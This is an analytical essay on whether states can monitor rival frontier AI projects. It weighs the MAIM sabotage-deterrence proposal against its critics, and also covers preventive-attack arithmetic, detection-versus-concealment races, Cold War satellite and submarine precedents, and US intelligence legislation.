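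If a state does not hold back, its rivals climb an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. The target can stop at each rung before its rivals move to the next. States would describe the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They would also build data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The model for that agreement is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

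In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM makes striking first the rule. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They see an advantage in prevention, because it does not require identifying an attacker or guaranteeing retaliation. But it does require much better monitoring, because a state must act on an estimate of what a rival is about to achieve rather than respond to an unmistakable nuclear explosion.

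### Whether rivals can see a dangerous project coming

Satellites show a data center's size but not its purpose, so the assumption that states can see each other's AI development holds much better for buildings than for the dangerous models they fear. This problem is central to Jason Ross Arnold's August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers, which raised four objections.

Arnold's main objection is that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and use of data may matter as much. Replying to Arnold and other critics the following month, Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that transparency could let a rival see more than it can by satellite. It probably could, but deterrence would then depend on access that no state now gives.

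Arnold also worries that a developer might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals understood what had happened. The reply is that, in most projections, fully automated AI research takes months to years to produce superintelligence, and that states could agree on an earlier line with a wider margin if this proves too optimistic. That is reasonable if the process takes six months. If it takes two weeks, states would have to rely on the earlier line, which a larger number of harmless projects would cross.

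The number of places to watch also makes monitoring difficult. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier work takes billions of dollars of hardware in data centers that are too big and hot to hide easily. For training runs, their argument is stronger than Arnold's. It is less convincing for new ideas, which a small team can develop anywhere.

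The remaining objection is that spying can itself cause escalation. A spy who can see how far a rival has come can often steal the work too, and the rival has reason to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. That is true, but a state that believes its survival depends on a project may not treat an intrusion as routine. It also can't easily tell whether an intruder in its network came to spy or to prepare an attack, which are adjacent steps on the escalation ladder.

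Hendrycks and Khoja's more general reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states toward early or mistaken attacks even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that an escalation ladder everyone understands would at least make those attacks smaller and easier to interpret.

The strength of this defense depends on what states would do without MAIM. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes the original argument as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. If the forecast is right, agreed rules for sabotage could prevent a wider war. But if most governments would otherwise leave each other's data centers alone, a public doctrine of sabotage would create a new danger.

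Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, fear that mutual monitoring could provoke attack. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which neither side knows exactly when the other's work has become dangerous, so each examines the other's projects with growing suspicion and could easily misread them. Arnold describes how such a balance could fail. Each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it has reason to attack first. Its rival knows this and so has the same incentive.

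On September 26, 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the claim was false, according to a National Interest analysis summarized in Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*. People caught this mistake in time, but checking a ship's cargo is far simpler than establishing what a rival's unreleased model can do.

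### Seven conditions for deterrence

A MIRI researcher's essay compares MAIM with seven conditions from the wider literature on deterrence. The table pairs the essay's doubts with the closest points in the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, who were mostly answering other critics. In the table, a "red line" is a development that would trigger sabotage.

| Condition | Doubt in the MIRI essay | Nearest reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
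|---|---|---|
| The rival can't reach its goal without crossing the red line | General progress brings dangerous skills with it, in small steps | Fully automated AI research is a distinct activity that states can forbid |
| The watcher can monitor the line | Even developers can't predict what their next model will do | The process would take months to years, and inspections would help |
| The watcher can communicate the line clearly | The original proposal defines no precise line | Vague threats can deter, and talks can sharpen them |
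| The watcher is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably only delay a project | Hardware is hard to bury, security is lax and supply chains are fragile |
| The watcher is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk a diplomatic crisis or war | Norms will change as officials grasp the stakes |
| The threat outweighs the gain | A delay is minor compared with world dominance | Threats can still raise costs and steer rivals to safer methods |
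| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear and uncertainty may encourage gambling | No state would race at all costs if it expected a firm response |

The reply's strongest point is that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. But an attack that blacks out a power grid is obvious once it has happened. Vagueness does more harm when the threatened party can't tell whether its ordinary work looks like a violation.

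The doubt about delay matters because deterrence can work in two ways. Denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while punishment persuades it that even success would bring unacceptable retaliation. Strategists usually regard denial as more stable. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. In the tabletop exercises that its author has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, and both AI programs continued at a slower pace. If sabotage can only slow a rival, a state that wants to stop it has to threaten punishment, up to and including war.

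Rehman and colleagues raise the related objection that a state giving up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against such a rival, because protecting the project would use up money that could have gone into research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal the rival's intentions. In that case, though, the monitoring states would be carrying out sabotage repeatedly rather than avoiding it through threats, and each time they would need to judge again what the rival was doing.

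The essay also argues that the reasoning behind MAIM is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But to threaten sabotage over a particular kind of research, a state must be able to tell whether that research is happening, and it would need the inspections to do so.

A state could avoid this circularity by tying its threat to something it can already see, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. The United States did this in 2002, and under threat of invasion Iraq let United Nations weapons inspectors return that November. They found no stockpiles of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but the United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. Threats can therefore win access, but access may not reassure a government that already expects the worst. The MIRI essay considers threats against assets unrelated to dangerous AI,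 and notes that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

### When an attack would pay

A simple formula shows how weak the evidence for an attack can be. A preventive attack pays if

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is right, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, L is the loss that a successful attack would avoid, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Dividing both sides by s × L gives the lowest value of p at which an attack pays: C ÷ (s × L).

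With illustrative values of 20 for C and 0.5 for s, leaders who expect to lose 100 if the rival succeeds need to be at least 40 percent sure the alarm is correct before attacking. Leaders who expect to lose 1,000 need to be only 4 percent sure. In the earlier example of 500 sites, a site flagged by AI had about a 7 percent chance of hiding a covert project. That chance is too low for an attack in the first case but high enough in the second, even though the alarm is very likely false.

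The next table adds a second, fully independent sensor, which raises the chance that a flagged site is covert to 59 percent. In the table, losses and gains apply separately to each site, an assumption real leaders could not make.

| Loss avoided | Belief needed | One sensor: 27 sites flagged, 7% | Two sensors: 3 sites flagged, 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | No attack | Attack on 3 sites, about 1 of them innocent |
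| 1,000 | 4% | Attack on 27 sites, about 25 of them innocent | Attack on 3 sites, about 1 of them innocent |

Whether better monitoring is stabilizing depends on how much leaders believe they could lose. If they fear an enormous loss, better monitoring spares about 24 innocent sites from attack, but if they fear a moderate one, it leads them to attack when they would otherwise have held back.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose a country owns 200 of the innocent sites and hides nothing. A system that wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites would flag about ten of them. If the country's rival attacked every flagged site, the country would lose about ten data centers despite complying, and might conclude that it had little to gain from restraint.

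Sabotage may not be able to stop a project, which makes it a weaker deterrent but also less tempting. If an attack only delayed the rival and so avoided a tenth of a loss of 1,000, the benefit would fall to 100, and the belief needed to justify attacking would rise from 4 percent to 40 percent.

Attacks with little downside for the attacker have the opposite effect. Karl Mueller notes, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that some ways of attacking AI projects have so little downside that even a tiny chance of success may not discourage the attacker. Suppose an attack would do the attacker 1 unit of harm, has a one-in-ten chance of success, and would avert a loss of 1,000 units if the threat is real. Attacking is then worthwhile if the attacker puts the chance that the threat is real above 1 percent. False alarms are therefore more likely to cause covert sabotage than missile strikes.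 However, the victim may respond, and its response may escalate to more severe attacks.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting. With a loss of 1,000 and an alarm that has a 7 percent chance of being right, attacking at once has an expected value of 0.07 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 15. If leaders could wait until they knew the truth and attack only a real project, the expected value would be 0.07 × (0.5 × 1,000 − 20), or about 34. Waiting is therefore better if leaders see at least a 45 percent chance that an attack will still be possible later. Warning time protects innocent sites even when leaders are willing to attack, but an adviser can remove that protection by persuading them that they will soon lose the chance.

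### What happens when a power shift is uncertain

*Known Unknowns* (2014), a game-theory study by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines how the visibility of a rival's weapons programme affects the risk of preventive war. In their model, a state can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of war deters the state and peace holds. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state is tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them once it is too late to stop it. The rival, knowing this, may attack without proof of the investment. They use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example.

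They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming, which is a problem for MAIM. The formula above suggests the same. Raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 1 halves the belief needed for an attack, from 40 percent to 20 percent when the loss is 100. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles. That might limit the damage from each attack but increase the number of mistaken ones.

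The model also gives MAIM some support, because it predicts peace when each side can see what the other is doing. But it assumes the power shift results from a military investment that a state could choose not to make. Companies do most frontier AI work for commercial reasons, and a government that stopped it would give up a great deal of economic growth. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an earlier result by the political scientist Robert Powell that fits this situation better: a coming power shift can lead to war even when both sides have complete information. A weakening state may know exactly what its rival is doing and still fear how the rival will behave once it is stronger.

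### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply research on preventive war to AI. They set out the variables that raise or lower the risk and consider them in three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

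This would reverse the usual picture, in which the state falling behind attacks the leader. One plausible explanation is that a state with AGI might expect its new capabilities to make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. If so, the leader's monitoring of states that are catching up would be the most dangerous kind. MAIM offers those states little protection, since the leader would already have the AGI that the threats were supposed to prevent.

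In the game Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams, some of which represent governments such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said that concern about such attacks had grown over time. The game shows that people find the reasoning for an attack persuasive, but not how often real leaders would act on it, because players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war.

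*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game designed to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks, military force or other preventive measures to slow each other down, and which conditions make the competition more or less stable. The game also examines how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect players' willingness to take risks, which is directly relevant to monitoring because monitoring is supposed to correct such beliefs. RAND presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it is too soon to treat them as a measure of how likely an attack is.

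Mathematical models can show which assumptions lead to conflict. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts by treating the rivalry between the United States and China as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the model, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding decisive weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as the misuse or spread of AI.

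In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary, but in Root's basic model both states sabotage each other. The exercises described in the MIRI essay ended in much the same way. But Root's model is a prisoner's dilemma, which leads to mutual harm by construction, so it can't establish that Washington and Beijing are in one.

In a different RAND model, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, each country chooses whether to speed up its AI development. Both speed up if they think being first is worth the risk of catastrophe, but they can gain from cooperating if they think the risk is greater. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), countries that face this choice repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, but only if they can detect it. Cooperation in this model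 therefore depends on good monitoring, as sabotage does in MAIM.

States may also respond differently to the same information. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Better monitoring would do little to prevent this, because a clear view of how far behind it was could make such a country lose hope.

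### How the rivalry may look from Beijing

MAIM assumes that China would find a large American lead intolerable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that this is not certain. He suggests that Chinese leaders might let the United States reach AGI first and then follow quickly, confident that China would use the technology better. Attacking American developers would then be self-defeating, because Beijing would want their research to succeed so that China could copy the results. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

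Mazarr reports that, by most accounts of Chinese official thinking, Chinese experts do not expect China to face a profound disadvantage soon. They see the competition as gradual and consider the spread and use of AI as important as having the best model. Mazarr was writing in early 2026, and progress since then may have changed some minds. But the September warning from the head of China's state security ministry was about a specific danger, the use of software flaws as weapons, and fell well short of a claim that China was about to lose its independence.

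Some Chinese scholars focus on preventing accidents. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes proposals from a dialogue between experts at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for incidents involving AI, so that one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Jiang also wants the United States and China to adopt the same definition of meaningful human control over military AI. Neither government has formally accepted the proposals.

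These ideas concern AI in military operations rather than attacks on data centers, but the hotline would be useful for both. If an automated defense responded to an intrusion and the other side mistook the response for a deliberate attack, a call might stop the exchange. A call could also help if a data center failed for ordinary reasons and its owner suspected sabotage. Experts have questioned how well the existing military channel between the two countries would work in a fast-moving crisis.

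A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that talk of an "AI race" makes any cooperation look like a concession. It recommends small practical steps rather than a grand bargain, and cites the hotlines and arms control of the Cold War. A modest precedent is the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes this agreement as a possible basis for talks about restraint in other uses of advanced AI. Such talks would reveal little about what a rival was training, but they could affect how leaders interpreted an ambiguous alarm.

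### Strategies that rely less on threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would also learn as much as it could about AI programs abroad, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare American society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. Resilience, the most important of these measures, includes protecting power grids and other infrastructure, improving cybersecurity, planning for disasters, and defending the AI industry itself.

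The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others. No single advance would then give one state complete dominance, and leaders would have no obvious moment to attack. Later in 2026, AI advanced much faster in mathematics than in many everyday tasks, which fits the prediction of uneven progress, but the recent acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic fits the prediction of gradual change less well. Uneven progress could still produce a sudden and frightening advantage in one important field, such as cyberattack.

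Mazarr's strategy requires broad monitoring, but it can tolerate more monitoring mistakes than MAIM. Intelligence agencies would track which capabilities were advancing fastest, look for signs of misuse or loss of control, and try to identify who was behind an attack. A false alarm might lead to an unnecessary security upgrade, whereas under MAIM it might lead to sabotage.

RAND's other proposal takes its name from nuclear strategy, in which a state that could "ride out" an attack did not have to respond the moment it detected one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the goal with the change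 from the 1950s, when both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when their forces were much more likely to survive one. Leaders could then wait before responding, and crises became less intense. Frelinger adds that the system could better tolerate mistakes.

The attack formula shows why this might work. In the case where the feared loss is 1,000, an attack is worthwhile once leaders are 4 percent sure that an alarm is real. If American data centers became resilient enough to halve China's chance of a successful attack, Chinese leaders would need to be 8 percent sure. The same threshold would apply to American leaders if the United States could counter enough of China's new weapons to halve its own feared loss. In both cases, the 7 percent alarm would no longer justify an attack. These halvings are illustrative and the margin is thin, but neither requires better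 monitoring.

AGI Rideout still requires good intelligence about military applications, because a government can't prepare a defense against a cyberweapon or a new kind of drone without some idea of what is coming. Released models and weapons tests would be more useful for this than a count of chips, and the government would often get this information before the weapons were in wide use.

Promises of restraint require a different kind of evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that an adversary may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten other states' survival. Suppose Chinese leaders put each of these chances at 50 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold. They would then see a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of facing such a threat. If monitoring proved that the United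 States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they would be unsure only about its use, and the chance would rise to 50 percent. American measures that halved the expected chance of hostile use would lower it to 25 percent.

Such measures are hard to make convincing. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, and even a sincere one might lose office or change its mind. Satellites and AI can't detect intentions that a government hasn't yet formed. The consequences that make promises credible today, such as damage to a country's reputation, may also seem minor to a state that has become vastly more powerful. The measures could still help in borderline cases, since they only have to reassure an uncertain rival enough that an attack doesn't seem worthwhile.

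MAIM and the two RAND proposals conflict most directly over protecting data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them vulnerable, because a fortified project looks like a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to harden, disperse and hide parts of its AI industry. Protecting nuclear missiles was reassuring because it let a state wait before retaliating. Protecting a data center also helps its owner survive an attack, but it lets the owner keep building a lead. A rival that feared only sabotage and accidents could accept that, but one that feared a decisive AI advantage might attack before the protection was finished. That rival would also have more trouble confirming that a hidden data center was harmless.

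## Whether monitoring starts a race in detection and concealment

If a country hides a data center, its rival has reason to search harder, which in turn gives the country reason to hide it better. If both countries behaved this way, monitoring could start a race between detection and concealment of AI projects, with each side using AI as one of its search tools.

### What would count as a race

In a detection race, each side improves its monitoring because the other has improved its monitoring or concealment. Monitoring can also grow for ordinary reasons. If an agency buys more images of Inner Mongolia because there are more data centers there, that is not part of a race. A detection race is also different from the race to build AI. A country could build as fast as possible while ignoring its rival's sites, and two countries that had agreed to stop building could still compete hard to catch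 each other cheating.

The best evidence of a race would be one side funding a sensor or spying operation soon after its rival adopted a new way of hiding, with officials saying they funded it to defeat that method. The rival would then respond in the same way. Rising budgets alone would be much weaker evidence.

Rivals can also react to each other without spending more and more. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the mathematics of arms races, showed that the outcome depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that each extra dollar of hiding leads the rival to spend 80 cents more on detection, and each extra dollar of detection leads to 50 cents more of hiding. A first $100 million of hiding then leads to $80 million of detection, which leads to another $40 million of hiding, and so on. Total extra hiding levels off:

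$100 million ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ $167 million

If the two responses multiplied to 1 or more, spending would never level off.

### From exposure to suspicion

Monitoring could start a race in detection and concealment because a rival that finds an AI project can steal from it or attack it. The owner would then hide, disperse or harden the project. The rival would see less from outside and turn to hackers and spies, and each side would take the other's behavior as a sign of bad intent.

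Companies announce most of their large sites, so exposure is a weaker cause than it sounds. A missile planner could find Colossus 2 without AI, for example. Better monitoring adds danger mainly for sites that owners have kept quiet.

Hiding a large data center underground would take time and money. Based on the extra construction time that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a one-year project would take two to four years longer. The capacity of the largest data centers has been growing so fast that the buried site could open with far less capacity than those rivals had built above ground. That growth may slow, and nobody is known to have built a frontier data center underground, so the delay's effect and the expense are both uncertain. Digging would also use money that could have bought chips, and expanding the site tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Even underground, the site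 would have to release its heat, which could help rivals detect it.

Karl Mueller points out, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a data center's owner pays most of the cost of hardening it in advance and may gain little if even one weak point remains. An attacker who can't destroy the data center can target its power supply or its engineers.

Mueller thinks most protective measures need not alarm a rival, since they add little offensive power. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even rumors of fortification could cause alarm. Whether a protective measure feeds a race in detection depends mainly on whether it hardens a site or hides it. A rival can still count a hardened site in plain view, so it has no new reason to search.

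Developers can hide their work much more cheaply by building data centers in the open and concealing what the chips are used for. Satellite images don't show whether a data center is training a model or running one for customers, so the owner only has to avoid disclosing which it is. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which further limits what remote sensors can detect.

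States monitoring their rivals therefore need intrusive methods even if no one hides a data center. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods, including hacking, intercepted messages and human sources. But they warn that such spying is adversarial and that its effectiveness is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident, writing that a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. Concealment might make intelligence agencies try harder, but it is not their main reason for spying, since they would want to do it even if every data center were in plain view.

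Nuclear testing offers some support for the last step, growing suspicion. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) says China and Russia have built extensive underground test ranges and taken steps to keep the international monitoring network from detecting their tests. It says a station in Kazakhstan still detected a Chinese test on June 22, 2020. China denies testing. The committee takes the recent expansion of China's test site as a sign that more complex tests will follow.

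But countries hide nuclear tests because they have promised not to conduct them. No international agreement forbids a large training run, so there is less reason to hide one. The clearest case of hiding in AI so far is Chinese developers concealing their use of banned American chips.

### Spying to measure and spying to copy

Spying on a rival only to measure its progress can also provide the means to copy that progress. The best way to find out how good an unreleased model is would be to run it, but running it outside the developer's own systems requires its weights, the learned values that make up the trained network. A government that obtains the weights to test the model can also use it. Research notes raise the same problem, because a document that explains how much a new training method helps will often explain the method too.

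In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. An intelligence analyst trying to estimate Google's computing power would have wanted many of these files.

The victim can sometimes tell the difference from the data leaving its network. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so copying it may produce a noticeable outflow. The theft of a memo a few pages long would be much harder to notice, and the memo could be worth a great deal to a competitor.

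Companies and governments will usually assume, with some reason, that a rival's intrusion is meant to steal research rather than measure progress. Mueller suggests that if China were content to follow the United States closely, it would make stealing American research a priority. The target will naturally tighten security, which also stops the rival from measuring its progress. If the rival then breaks in more deeply to resume monitoring, the target sees a more serious attempt at theft. This could produce a race even if neither government cared about winning one.

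American law is moving toward tighter security. The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would deny intelligence funds to national laboratories that admit people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Such a ban might stop some spies, but it would also end visits in which foreign scientists harmlessly learn what American scientists are doing.

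### Satellites and the missile gap

The strongest historical case for monitoring comes from the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with more photographs from the new Corona satellites and other evidence, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

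The correction did not end the arms race. Kennedy had already sped up American missile programs, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A Pentagon official announced American superiority in October 1961, which exposed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles as a bluff. The satellites had reduced exaggerated American fears, but Soviet leaders now knew that their weakness was exposed.

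In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, which included satellites. They also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment, although neither had to change its existing construction practices. The arms race continued, but both countries accepted these rules because they wanted limits on missiles and would not have trusted those limits without a way to check them.

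### The hunt for submarines

Missile submarines deter an attack because the enemy can't find them all, so a sensor that reliably located them would threaten a country's ability to retaliate.

The Cold War at sea fits the definition of a race in detection and concealment, in both timing and motive. The United States laid listening devices on the seabed that could pick up noisy Soviet submarines from far away. The Soviet Union learned how vulnerable its submarines were, partly from John Walker, an American navy officer who sold it secrets for 17 years, and built quieter ones. The US Navy responded with listening arrays towed behind ships, and later with powerful active sonar.

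AI might restart that race. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that the decade to 2040 brings a century's progress. Before the last of 12 planned Columbia-class submarines entered service, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what the navy had expected at the end of the submarine's life. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects states to find countermeasures, though these could be costly and bring dangers of their own. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters can't reach them.

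### Which case AI projects resemble

Large data centers are more like missile silos than submarines because they are fixed, hard to hide from above, and able to operate while rivals watch. Counting them can also reduce exaggerated fears. Epoch AI's finding that Huawei's Horinger site is far smaller than Colossus 2 is a small example.

Data centers are less like silos in two respects. Counting silos measured much of the threat because they held the missiles Americans feared, but counting data centers does not measure a rival's unreleased models. Both superpowers could also tolerate surveillance of their silos partly because they had submarines that the other side could not reliably find. A country whose data centers are visible needs a similar assurance that attacking them would not be worthwhile.

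A nuclear power's nuclear forces already give it part of that assurance, whether or not its data centers are hidden. It can also store copies of a model's weights in several secret places at little cost. An attack on its data centers would then destroy the means to run and improve the model at scale, but not the model itself. Neither protection would stop a covert cyberattack from ruining a training run before there was a finished model to copy.

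If governments adopted a policy of sabotaging rivals' AI projects, those projects would become more like submarines, in that their best protection might be secrecy. Every improvement in detection would look like preparation for an attack. The deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could therefore create the race in concealment that they want states to avoid. They hope to prevent this through agreements not to fortify data centers.

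### What governments have ordered

The American government has asked for better information about foreign AI, but its published orders are mostly about protecting American AI. In a national security memorandum in October 2024, President Biden told officials to review intelligence priorities so that agencies could better identify foreign threats to the American AI industry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 more directly recommends that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects", according to the research institute IAPS, but a recommendation does not provide funding. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* names the Energy Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Council as partners in assessing what those projects mean for national security.

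Congress created a firmer duty in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) sets up a committee of senior Pentagon officials who must assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI. But the law gives the committee no new means of collecting intelligence. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part of the report will be public. Its mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

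The same act requires a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on China's advances in biotechnology. Its list of intelligence provisions includes no such estimate on Chinese AI.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 follow a similar pattern. The House committee's version would significantly increase funding for the use of frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, and would have agencies evaluate AI tools for analyzing public information. That would make AI more useful for monitoring, but agencies could use it on any target, from Russian troops to drug smugglers. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) likewise describes the Senate version as paying for more intelligence officers and more collection against adversaries in general.

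The Senate bill has 11 sections on AI, and none orders agencies to track the progress of foreign frontier developers. One requires an intelligence assessment of what a particular buyer might do with AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses its export. Another would fund research into how the agencies' own use of AI could cause inadvertent escalation. In its accompanying report, the Senate Intelligence Committee is far more specific about Chinese activity near the Moon. It demands a review of current intelligence collection, a plan to improve it significantly, and a list of the funding needed in each of five years. The committee also complains of low funding for commercial satellite images, which would be unlikely if the government were racing to see more.

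These documents give an incomplete picture because the detailed budgets are secret. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the main intelligence program in 2027, but the public figure does not show how much would go toward monitoring Chinese AI. A plan like the one for the Moon could be in the classified annex.

There are also a few signs of hiding and hardening. The House bill would enforce limits on what satellite companies with government contracts can publish, after a war in which Chinese firms posted pictures of American forces. Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan Charts High Stakes Path to Global Dominance* reports that the administration has begun an effort to build attack-resistant data centers for classified work. The effort is meant to protect secret data and systems, and nothing suggests that Chinese satellites prompted it.

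China publishes much less than the United States about what its intelligence agencies collect. It has gathered foreign research systematically since the 1950s, when it founded a national institute for scientific and technical information, so its interest in American AI need not be a response to American surveillance. The state security ministry's public warning about Claude and GPT shows that senior officials follow American models, but it does not show that they have ordered more monitoring in response to US actions.

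The public evidence does not yet show a race in detection and concealment. The closest thing to one is the contest over export controls and distillation, in which Chinese companies disguise what they buy or copy and American agencies and companies try to detect it. Each side reacts to the other, but each mostly does only one of these things, and the cause is American prohibitions rather than fear of being watched. The rest looks like ordinary growth in intelligence work and in security against theft. That could change quickly if either country openly threatened to sabotage the other's data centers, because secrecy would then matter much more.

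## How monitoring and its findings can be verified

Rivals have less reason to hide or attack AI projects if they can check each other's claims. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites for a similar reason. For frontier AI, a government needs to know how often its detection system is right, whether a particular alarm is correct, and whether a rival's account of its own work is true. Each question requires different evidence, because a detector that is usually right can still be wrong about a particular site, and correctly locating a data center doesn't show whether a rival is telling the truth about what happens inside it. The first two questions mostly concern AI used for monitoring, while the third mostly concerns the AI being monitored, although AI may also do the inspecting.

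### Testing a detection system

The simplest test is to run the system on data centers whose capacity or use the testers already know, preferably ones not used to build it. A rival's secret data centers would not be available for such a test, so a government would have to use its own sites and those of friendly companies.

Monitoring can be tested with a blind trial, in which the analysts don't know the correct answers. The owner of a data center could switch a hall between training and serving customers on a schedule shared only with the referees, and disguise some of the training. Each week, the analysts would report what they thought the hall was being used for. The United States ran this kind of trial for nuclear disarmament in 1967, when Field Test 34 mixed fake warheads with real ones awaiting dismantlement. More access helped the inspectors spot the fakes, but it also exposed more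 classified information.

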